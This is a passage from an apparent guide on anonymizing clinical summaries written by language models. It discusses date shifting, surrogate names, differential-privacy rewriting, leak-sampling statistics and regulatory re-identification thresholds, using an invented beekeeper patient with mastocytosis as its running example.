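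The 95 percent figure is an average over all summaries, so the method may do worse for patients with rare diseases. The figure also holds only while the attack and the way of writing summaries stay the same. In a test on blog posts, the right author was among the candidates 94 percent of the time, but this fell to 83.5 percent when the researchers gave the attacker one earlier post per author instead of ten and kept the old cut-off. A hospital that changes its summarizing model would have to set the cut-off again.

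Counting matches in the hospital's records also misses what people outside the hospital know, such as what a local newspaper printed about Ruth's brother. For patients with few matches or unusual stories, a colleague who hasn't seen the original record should also run the motivated intruder test.

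## Rewriting or blurring the details that identify indirectly

A linkage test may show that only a handful of patients fit a summary. The hospital then has to change some of the details that narrow the group, and readers often want those same details. It can delete a detail, generalize it to a broader term, shift it by a fixed amount, replace it with an invented one, or add random noise. Each change costs Ruth Calloway's readers something different:

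| Change | In Ruth's record | In the released text | What readers lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | Her brother died after a wasp sting in 2019 | (nothing) | The next doctor has less reason to test for an inherited trait. A researcher may count her as having no family history. |
| Generalize | Commercial beekeeper | Outdoor work | The allergy clinic can't judge how often she will be stung. A researcher can't compare beekeepers with gardeners. |
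| Shift | Stung July 9, home July 16, clinic July 30 | Stung August 18, home August 25, clinic September 8 | The next doctor can't tell when the appointment is. A researcher can't study which months are worst for stings. |
| Replace | Commercial beekeeper | Landscape gardener | The clinic would advise on the wrong hazard. A researcher would count a gardener who doesn't exist. |
| Add noise | Tryptase 38 ng/mL | Tryptase 41 ng/mL | Very little in this case. |

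Adding noise to a lab value does more harm when the value is near a diagnostic threshold. For example, a tryptase level that stays above 20 ng/mL counts toward a diagnosis of systemic mastocytosis. Changing 38 to 41 makes no difference, but changing 21 to 18 would remove a piece of evidence for the disease.

Deleting or generalizing a detail leaves the rest of the text true. The other three changes add false statements, so the hospital has to tell recipients which kinds of detail it has altered.

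### Shifting dates

Moving all of a patient's dates by the same number of days preserves the intervals between them. In an example from *TIDE 2.0* (Posada, Datta and Desai, 2026), a visit on March 15 and a follow-up call on March 29 become March 25 and April 8, still 14 days apart. The software calculates each patient's shift from a secret key, so the same patient gets the same shift in every note and the hospital doesn't have to store a list of shifts.

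The size of the shift matters. In the SHIELD notes, Posada and colleagues shifted dates by 3 to 90 days. Moving Ruth's sting forward by 90 days would put it in October, when few bees are flying in Vermont. Moving it by three days would keep the season, but a neighbor who remembers an ambulance in early July could still recognize her.

Software can't add ten days to a vague date like "May 2023", so such dates need different treatment. Hellemans, Stroobants and colleagues (2026), in *MedDeID enables locally governed clinical-text de-identification from real or synthetic training data*, treat "May 2023" as the interval from May 1 to May 31. A ten-day shift gives May 11 to June 10, which the software writes as "May/June 2023". With the 40-day shift in the table, the year of the brother's death would become "2019/2020", which would barely hinder a search for his obituary.

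MedDeID also rounds ages, more finely for children than for adults. Rounding a two-month-old's age to whole years would give "0 years old", which is of little use to a pediatrician. MedDeID rounds older patients' ages to whole years, so Ruth would still be 61.

Date shifting sometimes fails. When people had already marked the dates and ages, MedDeID converted 0.8 percent of them wrongly in Belgian hospital notes and 3.0 percent in primary care notes, mostly because it couldn't handle their format. When it also had to find them, the failure rates were 3.4 and 6.0 percent. A single failure can expose a patient's other dates. If a summary of Ruth's stay gives the sting as August 18 in one sentence and July 9 in another, a reader can subtract one from the other to get the size of the shift, then recover all her real dates.

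Even a perfect date shift preserves the intervals between events. Someone with the hospital's visit records could look for a patient who went home after seven days and came back 14 days later. Hellemans and colleagues cite an audit at the University of California, San Francisco, which estimated that shifted dates left fewer than 0.025 percent of patients at risk of re-identification. The hospital had released notes on 2.75 million patients, so nearly 700 people could still be at risk.

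### Invented names

Realistic substitutes, called surrogates, work well for names because researchers rarely need the real ones. In TIDE 2.0, each name gets the same surrogate in every note, so a researcher can follow one patient or doctor through the records. If the hospital uses a new key for its next release, recipients can't use surrogates to match patients across the two releases, though they could still try to match them by comparing medical details.

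Different people occasionally get the same surrogate. In a test by Posada and colleagues, this affected 0.4 percent of 2,000 names and 3.3 percent of 20,000. A shared surrogate could merge two patients' histories, though it doesn't reveal anyone's identity.

Surrogates also give some cover to names that the software misses, since a leftover "Calloway" looks like one more invention.

### What differential privacy guarantees for text

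Differential privacy limits how strongly an output can depend on its input. Methods for text usually apply it to one token at a time, replacing each token with one drawn at random. For any two possible originals *w* and *w*′, and any replacement *z*, the probabilities must satisfy

*P*(*z* | *w*) ≤ *e*^ε × *P*(*z* | *w*′)

If ε is 0, the replacement reveals nothing about the original. If ε is 1, one original can be at most 2.7 times as likely as another to produce a given replacement. An attacker who starts out thinking that "beekeeper" and "dentist" are equally likely to be the original could then be at most 73 percent sure of either word after seeing the replacement.

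If ε is 25, the limit is *e*^25, or about 72 billion. The attacker could then be practically certain of the original, and the guarantee would still hold. ε also adds up over a text, so replacing 19 tokens at 25 each gives a total of 475.

The guarantee limits only the worst case, so the method may still protect patients well. But it is too weak to provide useful assurance, so the evidence for privacy has to come from testing the rewritten text against attacks.

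### DP-IPI: rewriting only the identifying phrases

Adding noise to every word of a clinical note damages the medicine along with the identifiers. Baroud, Meisenbacher and colleagues (2026), in *DP-IPI*, therefore limit it to phrases that identify indirectly. They tested the method on about 24,000 hospital admission notes from MIMIC-III, which already had names and other direct identifiers removed. It works in three steps:

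1. A small language model marks the indirect identifiers. The researchers trained and tested it on 100 discharge summaries in which people had marked family members, work, criminal history, appearance, lifestyle, unusual circumstances, relative times, and hospitals and their staff.
2. For each token in a marked phrase, another small model scores possible replacements by how well they fit the context. The software picks one at random, favoring good fits more strongly when ε is larger.
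3. The software copies every other token unchanged.

For comparison, the researchers also rewrote every token, once with a general model and once with a biomedical one. To test how useful the notes were, they trained models to predict outcomes from them, including which procedures each patient would have. The table shows the results at an ε of 25 per token. The procedure prediction scores are AUCs, where guessing scores 50.

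| Notes | Procedure prediction | Patient identified among 500 | Patient identified among 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct identifiers removed | 80.13 | 99.32% | 99.60% |
| DP-IPI | 80.11 | 8.00% | 26.00% |
| Every token rewritten, general model | 66.92 | 10.00% | 26.80% |
| Every token rewritten, biomedical model | 66.52 | 1.28% | 10.40% |
| Guessing | 50 | 0.2% | 2% |

DP-IPI kept the notes as useful for this prediction as the originals and protected patients about as well as full rewriting with the general model. Full rewriting with the biomedical model protected patients much better but made the notes much less useful.

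An invented patient file in the paper shows how both methods can distort a record. Full rewriting changed "methadone", the patient's treatment for opioid addiction, to "meth". It also changed high blood pressure to diabetes and his wife to a husband. DP-IPI kept the methadone and the high blood pressure but introduced other errors. The patient had chronic lung disease and had smoked a pack a day for 30 years. DP-IPI changed the tobacco to alcohol and the 30 years to 50 months. It also changed "unemployed for 6 years" to "dissatisfied for 16 decades", but kept his old job as a union carpenter.

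A hospital couldn't give anyone that text to read. The prediction scores don't reflect the problem, probably because they depend mostly on diagnoses and symptoms that DP-IPI doesn't change.

### What the simulated attacker knew

The researchers had no outside information about the patients, so they had Qwen2.5 write a biography of 50 to 100 words from each original note, covering the patient's job, family, habits, appearance and any unusual events. They trained an attacking model to identify each patient from these biographies. Then they had Qwen2.5 write new biographies from the rewritten notes and tested whether the attacking model could still identify the patients.

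For the unprotected notes, both biographies came from the same text, so a success rate of 99 percent was almost guaranteed. A real attacker would have an obituary or a neighbor's memories, which contain gaps and mistakes, and so would do worse even against the original notes. The fall from 99.32 to 8.00 percent therefore probably overstates how much DP-IPI would reduce the risk in practice.

The test also leaves out the important risk that an attacker could identify someone from a diagnosis, because the researchers told Qwen2.5 to exclude medical information from the attacker's biographies. DP-IPI would leave Ruth's systemic mastocytosis in the text word for word, and that wouldn't affect its result on this test. The biographies mostly cover the kinds of detail that DP-IPI rewrites, which further favors the method. Baroud and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who has full texts instead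 of biographies is much harder to stop.

Despite these advantages, the 8 percent success rate is 40 times the rate for guessing. When the attacker knew that all 50 candidates were in the released data, the success rate was 26 percent.

Some of the remaining risk comes from the detector. It found 94 percent of the indirect identifiers in its test, but almost nine in ten of those were times or references to hospitals and staff. It found all 73 mentions of family but only 37 percent of the 30 unusual circumstances. It would probably mark the mention of Ruth's brother but could easily miss her collapse after a single sting, which is what people in Ashby Falls would remember.

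The choice of detector may matter more than Baroud and colleagues suggest. In their own comparison, using DeBERTa as the detector slightly improved overall detection, but the attacker identified 21.2 percent of patients among 500 instead of 8.0 percent. Weakening the noise by raising ε from 25 to 100 had a smaller effect, increasing the attacker's success rate only to 12.8 percent.

The study doesn't compare random replacement with simply deleting or generalizing the marked phrases, so we can't tell whether replacement protects patients any better than deletion would. Deletion would at least have avoided introducing false details such as 16 decades of dissatisfaction.

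Adding light noise, at an ε of 100, to all the other tokens cut the success rate among 500 candidates to 2.48 percent and lowered procedure prediction to 74.20.

### The trade-off score does not match its formula

The paper combines privacy and usefulness in one score, which is the average privacy gain minus the average loss of utility:

γ = ½ Σ (1 − *P*ₚ/*P*_b) − ⅓ Σ (1 − *U*ₚ/*U*_b)

Here *P* stands for two measures of privacy risk and *U* for three measures of utility. The subscript *p* marks the rewritten notes and *b* the originals. These are the values for DP-IPI at an ε of 25:

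- **Privacy gains:** The attacker's average success rate fell from 99.46 to 17.00 percent, a gain of 0.83. GPT-4o-mini counted 2.95 remaining identifiers per note instead of 14.29, a gain of 0.79. The average gain is 0.81.
- **Utility losses:** Prediction got worse by about 0.01, and similarity of meaning fell by 0.02. Coherence fell by 0.43, because perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a language model finds the wording, rose from 90 to 157. The average loss is 0.15.

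The score should therefore be about 0.66, but the paper reports 0.80. For full rewriting with the general model, the same calculation gives about 0.42 instead of the reported 0.73. The calculation matches both published scores if the loss of coherence is set to zero. That could happen if someone divided the two perplexities the wrong way round and then capped the result at 1.

The correction widens DP-IPI's lead over full rewriting from 0.07 to 0.24. But the published scores make both methods look better than they are, because they don't reflect how badly the rewritten text reads.

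### Noise in Dutch notes and in medical answers

*Differentially Private De-identification of Dutch Clinical Notes* compared three approaches on 102 intensive care notes: masking identifiers, adding noise to every word, and masking before adding noise. Only masking by a language model followed by noise kept leakage below 10 percent, which supports masking first, at least for privacy.

To measure utility, the researchers trained models on the processed notes. One task was to label drugs and disorders, and the other was to decide whether a drug had caused a disorder. The table shows the best F1 scores, where 1 is perfect, at any noise level:

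| Notes used for training | Labeling drugs and disorders | Linking a drug to a disorder |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.91 | 0.62 |
| Masked by a language model | 0.97 | 0.59 |
| Noise only | 0.48 | 0.32 |
| Masked by entity-recognition software, then noise | 0.51 | 0.30 |
| Masked by a language model, then noise | 0.45 | 0.33 |

Masking alone barely lowered the scores, but adding noise then roughly halved both. The researchers conclude that masking first also makes the noisy text more useful, but these best scores are almost the same with or without it. Sixteen of the 48 results for labeling with noise are exactly 0.1854, which suggests that those models put everything in one category. The best scores also required an ε of 512 or more per token, far above the level of about 10 where the researchers say the formal guarantee fades.

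The masking in this study covered rare diseases and their treatments as well as names and places. In Ruth's summary, it would replace "systemic mastocytosis" with a tag. This would make her much harder to find, but it would also make the summary useless to anyone studying the disease.

Guan and colleagues added noise as a model wrote answers to medical questions. At each step, their software took the model's 20 most likely next tokens and either kept the top choice or replaced it with one of the other 19. At an ε of 1, the example setting in the paper, it would keep the top choice with probability *e*/(*e* + 19), or about one time in eight.

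With this noise, Med42-v2-8B leaked 20.5 percent of sensitive facts, down from 72.8 percent and the lowest share in the study's main comparison. However, utility fell from 3.87 to 3.03 out of 5, and 31.3 percent of answers still leaked at least one sensitive fact. The model leaked 22.7 percent of indirect identifiers and signs of prominence with noise, compared with 9.3 percent after fine-tuning.

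The formal guarantee is also weaker than it looks. An ε of 1 per token adds up to 300 over a 300-token answer. And the patient's record influences which 20 tokens are on the list. If "hive" makes the list only when the patient is a beekeeper, its appearance in the answer reveals that she is one, however randomly the software chose it.

### Fitting the changes to the purpose

The same anonymization method can make a text less useful for one task but barely affect another. *TAU-EVAL* (Loiseau, Sileo and colleagues, 2025) tested several anonymizers on texts for seven kinds of task. When Gemini 1.5 Flash removed personal details, accuracy in judging whether a film review was positive fell only from 95.2 to 94.8 percent, but accuracy in judging whether one clinical statement follows from another fell from 66.3 to 61.9 percent. When language models instead rewrote the texts to disguise the author's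 style, accuracy on the clinical task fell to between 41 and 49 percent, compared with 33 percent for random guessing.

Purpose also affects whether to delete a fact or replace it with an invented one. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying the Privacy-Utility Trade-off in LLM Interactions*, tested both on 384 chatbot prompts that each contained five sensitive statements. Another model scored the quality of the replies. When people wanted a concrete task done, deleting their health information raised the score by 0.19 points, while replacing it with invented health facts lowered the score by about 14 points because the chatbot treated those facts as true and solved the wrong problem. When people wanted a personal or supportive conversation, invented health facts scored 1.64 points higher than deletion.

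These were chat prompts, and the points have no natural unit, but the same reasoning applies to summaries. An invented diagnosis in Ruth's summary could match her to the wrong clinical trial, while a missing one would only leave her unmatched.

An invented life story may be acceptable in a teaching case. *Anonpsy* tested several instructions for a language model, including one to keep the diagnosis, the severity and the order in which symptoms developed, but replace jobs, family structure and unusual life events with similar ones. Ruth might become a groundskeeper whose cousin nearly died of a hornet sting. Students could learn the same medicine from her case, but a researcher couldn't use it as data. An insider might still recognize her, as the psychiatrists' ratings of such rewrites suggested.

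Other methods try to work out automatically what to keep. Shen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *You Only Anonymize What Is Not Intent-Relevant*, have a language model identify what a text is for and collect all the clues to each personal attribute. The method then sets a limit on how much of each attribute may remain, and the model rewrites the clues that the purpose doesn't require. Collecting clues would help with Ruth's summary. If a hospital changes "beekeeper" to "outdoor work" but leaves the instruction to stay away from the hives, it has hidden nothing. (A careless model might even take "hives" for the rash.)

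On one set of Reddit-style posts, an attacking model's average accuracy in guessing personal attributes fell from 65.0 to 35.3 percent, and its accuracy in guessing occupation fell from 57.4 to 20.4 percent. On another set, an older method protected privacy better but changed the text more. Shen and colleagues did not test clinical text, where a summary's purpose depends on who receives it and may not be clear from the text itself.

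A hospital could instead specify the purpose and let software search for suitable instructions. In *Adaptive Text Anonymization*, Loiseau, Sileo and colleagues (2026) started with a one-line request and had a local model revise it repeatedly, using privacy and utility scores on 111 training and 111 validation examples. The search produces several instructions that balance privacy and utility differently, and the hospital could choose among them.

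The medical test used exam questions about invented patients. It measured utility as the share of questions for which a model could still pick the right diagnosis, and privacy as how much the writing style had changed. For Qwen3-30B, the search raised the privacy score from 3.5 to 24.6 but lowered diagnostic accuracy from 58.6 to 45.9 percent. For Gemma-3-27B, both improved, and accuracy rose from 46.8 to 56.8 percent. A method that added noise at an ε of 100 changed the style most but left accuracy at 9.8 percent.

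Changing the style would do little to protect Ruth, because nobody would recognize her from her doctor's prose. The search can only improve what the scores measure, so a hospital would need to replace the style score with a linkage test and have clinicians define utility for each use. A study of inherited sting reactions needs the detail about her brother but not her beekeeping. For a study of occupational allergy, the hospital could keep "beekeeper" and leave out the brother. But anyone who obtained both versions could combine the two details.

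## Deciding whether a summary can be released, and to whom

A hospital that has blurred and tested its summaries still has to decide who may receive them. It will mainly rely on two numbers that are easy to misread: how many summaries in a reviewed sample contained a leak, and how many patients fit each summary.

### What a clean sample proves

Suppose a hospital wants to release 10,000 summaries. Reviewers check 300 chosen at random and find no leaks. The leak rate in the whole batch could still be about 1 percent, or 100 summaries.

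If a share *p* of summaries contain a leak, the chance of drawing *n* clean ones in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. When *p* is 1 percent and *n* is 300, that chance is 4.9 percent. A hospital that finds no leaks in 300 summaries and accepts being wrong one time in 20 can therefore rule out leak rates above about 1 percent, but not lower ones. The highest plausible rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of clean summaries.

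| Leak rate to rule out | Leaking summaries in 10,000 | Clean summaries needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 299 |
| 0.5% | 50 | 598 |
| 0.1% | 10 | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 1 | 29,956 |

The number in the last row exceeds the batch size because the formula assumes the batch is much larger than the sample. If exactly one of the 10,000 summaries leaks, reviewers would have to read 9,500 of them for a 95 percent chance of finding it.

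If the reviewers find one leak in 300 summaries, the true rate could be as high as 1.6 percent. Correcting that summary doesn't make the sample clean, because similar leaks probably remain among the 9,700 summaries that nobody has read. The hospital also can't keep drawing new samples until one is clean, because a batch with a 1 percent leak rate would produce at least one clean sample in ten tries about 40 percent of the time.

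These figures also hold only if reviewers notice every leak. If they catch only a share *s* of the leaking summaries, the highest plausible rate becomes 3/(*ns*). Reviewers who catch half of them can rule out only rates above 2 percent. Even trained annotators miss identifiers. In the ten most disputed notes from Texas Children's Hospital, they had missed at least one in eight. A hospital can estimate its own reviewers' miss rate by planting known leaks in the sample. If reviewers find 40 of 50, the hospital needs about 375 clean summaries instead of 300 to rule out a 1 percent rate.

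A larger sample doesn't help reviewers catch details they aren't looking for. Reviewers whose list omits occupations could miss "beekeeper" in every summary they read. A random sample can also miss unusual patients. If 20 patients in the batch have stories as distinctive as Ruth Calloway's, a sample of 300 has a 54 percent chance of including none of them. The hospital should identify these patients and review all of their summaries.

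### The 9 percent threshold

The best-known official thresholds limit the risk of re-identification, not the rate of leaks. They come from drug regulators, which publish the clinical trial reports that companies submit when seeking drug approval. These reports include narratives, which are short accounts of what happened to individual participants and resemble clinical summaries.

In the 2018 version of its guidance, the European Medicines Agency recommends a "conservative" threshold of 0.09 for the risk that a participant could be re-identified. A participant's risk is 1 divided by the number of people who share the same indirect identifiers. For public release, the agency advises companies to use the maximum risk, so whether a report passes depends on the participant who is easiest to identify.

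Health Canada's *Public Release of Clinical Information* encourages the same threshold and equates it with a group of 11 patients. One in 11 is 9.09 percent, so a strict reading would require 12. The guidance assigns a risk of 100 percent to any direct identifier, such as a name.

The European Medicines Agency (EMA) based the 9 percent figure on recommendations from the US Institute of Medicine and on earlier public releases of health data. It is therefore a convention, and companies may choose another threshold if they justify it. In its *Anonymisation Report Form Instructions* (2024), which also cover submissions to Health Canada, the EMA repeats the figure and asks companies to report the risk before anonymization, the target, and the remaining risk.

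Companies have often not calculated the number. The European Medicines Agency's *Analysis of clinical reports published in the context of Policy 0070* covers 29 products that were neither generics nor drugs for rare diseases. Companies judged the risk in words such as "low" for 26 of them and calculated a figure for only two. The 2024 instructions require companies to justify using words instead of numbers.

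The calculation also depends on which population the hospital counts. Health Canada allows anything from the patients in one trial to everyone in a geographic area. Ruth's risk is below 1 percent if the hospital counts everyone in the country, since hundreds of Americans might fit her released summary, but it could be 100 percent if the hospital counts only its own patients, since she may be the only one who fits. A hospital that publishes summaries under its own name reveals where the patients were treated, so it should count only its own patients.

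### A leak rate is not a re-identification risk

A leak rate can't be compared directly with a threshold for re-identification risk, because a leak rate is a share of summaries and re-identification risk is the chance that someone picks the right person. If 1 percent of the summaries in a batch of 10,000 leak patients' names, those 100 people each have a re-identification risk of 100 percent, so the batch fails a 9 percent threshold.

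The leak rate can also be high when patients are hard to identify. If every summary includes "he" or "she", the leak rate is 100 percent by the strictest definition, but each patient may share a description with hundreds of others.

An average risk, such as the 0.34 percent from the New York linkage test, can't be compared with a 9 percent maximum either. If 9,999 patients each belong to a group of 1,000 and one patient is unique, the average risk is 0.11 percent but the maximum is 100 percent.

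### Three kinds of release

Health Canada calculates overall risk by multiplying the risk in the data by the risk in the context, which depends on who receives the data and under what controls. For public release, it assumes the context risk cannot be reduced, so the overall risk equals the data risk. Release to a small, select group has a lower context risk.

For example, if three patients fit a summary, its data risk is 33 percent, which is too high for a public website. If the hospital thinks there is a one in ten chance that anyone on an approved research team would try to identify the patient, the overall risk is 3.3 percent. The method's weakness is that the one in ten is usually a guess. The result still depends on the recipient, so it makes sense to follow the process of the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario, which starts with the type of release and then sets the threshold.

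**Public release** allows the least detail. Visitors to the European Medicines Agency (EMA) and Health Canada websites must accept terms that prohibit re-identification, but both regulators still treat publication there as public release, since almost anyone can accept the terms. The hospital can't recall downloaded copies, so the text has to withstand future methods of identification as well as current ones. The EMA warns most about dates and places, which are often the easiest details to find elsewhere. It is less concerned about laboratory values. Its *Clinical Data Publication (CDP)* (2025) notes that even the patients probably don't know their own values.

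**Release under a data use agreement** allows more. Researchers must complete training and sign an agreement before they can download clinical notes from MIMIC, a collection of hospital records that people often call public. The agreement forbids them to try to identify anyone or to share the data with others. These controls supplement de-identification. As Jiang and colleagues describe, MIMIC's creators used software to find and replace names, addresses and other listed identifiers. Under T-CAIREM's *De-Identification Policy* (2023), researchers are likewise expected to de-identify data before they submit it to a health data repository in Toronto.

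An agreement gives the hospital someone to hold responsible, but the hospital can't see what happens on a researcher's computer. An agreement also can't prevent accidental recognition. In one of the EMA's scenarios, a reader happens to know a participant well enough to guess who it is.

**A secure environment** lets researchers analyze data without taking personal data out of it. The European Health Data Space, an EU law on sharing health records, will require such an environment for research and other uses beyond a patient's own care. Researchers will need a permit and may not try to identify anyone. According to the European Commission's *European Health Data Space Regulation (EHDS)*, they may see pseudonymized data only if anonymized data is insufficient for their purpose. Patients can opt out, although authorities may still use their data for certain purposes in the public interest.

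The law entered into force in March 2025, but most of it doesn't apply yet. According to the European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions on the European Health Data Space* (2026), the rules on research use will apply from March 26, 2029 for most kinds of data, and from March 26, 2031 for others, such as genetic data. Discharge reports also have a 2031 deadline, but that is for sharing them for patients' care. The technical rules are unfinished. In September 2026 the Commission was collecting comments on a draft for the network that will connect the national systems, according to Europalov's *Kommisjonens gjennomføringsforordning … om HealthData@EU* (2026), a Norwegian page on EU legislation.

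A hospital might divide the details in Ruth's record like this:

| Detail | Public website | Data use agreement | Secure environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age 61 | "Adult" | "Late middle age" | 61 |
| July 9 to July 16 | "A week" | Shifted dates | Real dates, if the study needs them |
| Commercial beekeeper | Leave out | "Outdoor work" | "Beekeeper", if the study needs it |
| Brother's fatal sting | Leave out | "Severe reaction in a close relative" | "Brother died after a sting" |
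| Systemic mastocytosis | Keep only if enough patients match | Keep | Keep |
| Tryptase 38 ng/mL | Keep | Keep | Keep |

If a researcher in the secure environment quoted Ruth's summary in an article, that would be a public release, so the quotation would have to meet the standard in the first column.

### How much risk is worth accepting?

The strongest case for removing more detail is that patients with unusual lives and illnesses face the greatest risk, and they often don't know that anyone has shared their records. A public release is permanent, and the tools for identifying people keep improving. Jiang and colleagues add that good care depends on patients being honest with their doctors, which depends on confidentiality. A patient who hides her drinking because she fears publication may get the wrong treatment, and her record will also mislead researchers.

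A hospital can't reduce privacy risk to zero without giving up most of the value of the data. Jiang and colleagues cite Paul Ohm, a legal scholar, who argued in 2009 that data can be useful or perfectly anonymous but never both. *Dispelling the Myths Surrounding De-identification* (Cavoukian and El Emam, 2011) defends anonymization as a strong tool for protecting privacy, despite its critics.

Refusing to release data also harms people, though we can't identify them. Doctors know how to treat Ruth partly because they studied earlier patients with mastocytosis, who were also easy to identify. If hospitals remove every unusual case from the data they release, research will neglect people like her. The European Commission expects better access to health data to save €11 billion over ten years. However, the Commission itself proposed the law to widen that access, and the law also covers the use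 of records in care, not only in research.

There is a stronger case for removing details from summaries on a public website, because the hospital can't control who reads them or what other information readers compare them with. In a secure environment, deleting a patient's occupation, such as "beekeeper", may ruin a study of occupational allergy and prevent very little harm. A hospital that wants to share detailed summaries should therefore work on controlling access before it considers accepting a higher risk in what it publishes.

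### One version for care and another for release

Ruth's allergy clinic needs details that a public website can't include, so the hospital needs two versions of her summary. Drug regulators already use two versions of a company's report, assessing the drug with the full report and publishing an anonymized copy. The EMA specifies that preparing the copy must not undermine the submission of the full report.

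The regulators' procedures also show how much work a second version takes. Health Canada asks companies for an annotated copy in which the text they want to hide is still readable, with a justification for each proposed redaction. After reviewing it, Health Canada requires a final copy with the approved redactions made permanent. It aims to publish within 120 days of starting the process. To avoid duplicate work, the two regulators are testing an arrangement in which only one reviews the documents and both publish them.

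Having the model write both versions would cost the hospital little, but people would have to check each one. If the allergy clinic later revised Ruth's diagnosis, staff would have to correct both. They could also send the wrong file. Posting the full version on a public website would be a serious breach, and sending the private version to the clinic could lead to dangerous advice. Clear labels and separate storage would reduce that risk. The hospital can also save work by preparing the private version only when it plans a release, and by basing it on the approved summary for care so that a reviewer can compare the two line by line.

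### Deciding on a batch that includes Ruth

Suppose Ruth's hospital has 170,000 patients and has prepared private versions of 10,000 summaries. It wants to post them on a public website, and a university team in another state has requested them for a study of severe sting reactions. The counts that follow are invented.

The hospital has its patients' real names, record numbers and birth dates, so it first uses software to search all 10,000 summaries for them. Staff correct the 12 summaries with matches. Reviewers then read 600 random summaries for leaks that an exact search would miss, such as nicknames and misspelled surnames. They find no real leaks, and they catch 80 percent of the leaks planted to test them. The highest plausible leak rate is therefore 3/(600 × 0.8), or about 0.6 percent, which is around 60 of the 10,000 summaries.

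Sixty possible leaks may be acceptable for a research team that has signed an agreement, but they are hard to defend on a public website. To rule out more than ten, reviewers would need to check about 3,750 summaries and find no leaks. At five minutes per summary, this would take one person eight weeks. The hospital decides to do this review before publishing anything.

It also runs a linkage test on every summary. Sixty summaries each match fewer than 11 of the hospital's patients. More blurring fixes 45 of them, but not the other 15, which include Ruth's.

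Ruth's diagnosis alone fits about 17 patients, a risk of 6 percent, so it would pass. Adding "late middle age" might leave five, a risk of 20 percent, and adding the near-fatal sting probably leaves only her. The hospital could leave out her age and the sting and publish only the disease and its treatment, but that version would be no use to anyone studying sting reactions.

The hospital withholds her summary from the website because too few patients match, further blurring would remove the point of the case, and local people may remember both the ambulance and her brother's death. A request from Ruth to be left out would also be a good reason to withhold it.

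The EMA is much more reluctant to withhold a patient's narrative. It accepts redaction of an entire narrative only in exceptional cases, and the company must justify it. But withholding a trial narrative could do much more harm than leaving one of 10,000 summaries off a hospital's website. The narrative may describe a side effect that influenced a drug's approval, so hiding it could mislead the public about the drug's safety.

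The hospital can give the university team the version that mentions outdoor work and a close relative's reaction. Ruth is still the only patient at the hospital who fits, so the data risk is 100 percent. To keep the overall risk below 9 percent, the hospital has to believe there is less than a 9 percent chance that anyone on the team will identify her, deliberately or by accident. That is reasonable for a few researchers in another state who have signed an agreement, don't have the hospital's patient list and have no connection to Ashby Falls. If the team needs to know about the bees or her brother's death, it should study the fuller version in a secure environment.

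The hospital should tell visitors to its website that it withheld 15 summaries, mainly of patients with rare conditions, so that nobody uses the collection to estimate how common those conditions are. It shouldn't list the diagnoses, because an entry such as "systemic mastocytosis, one patient, bee sting" would reveal much of what it withheld.
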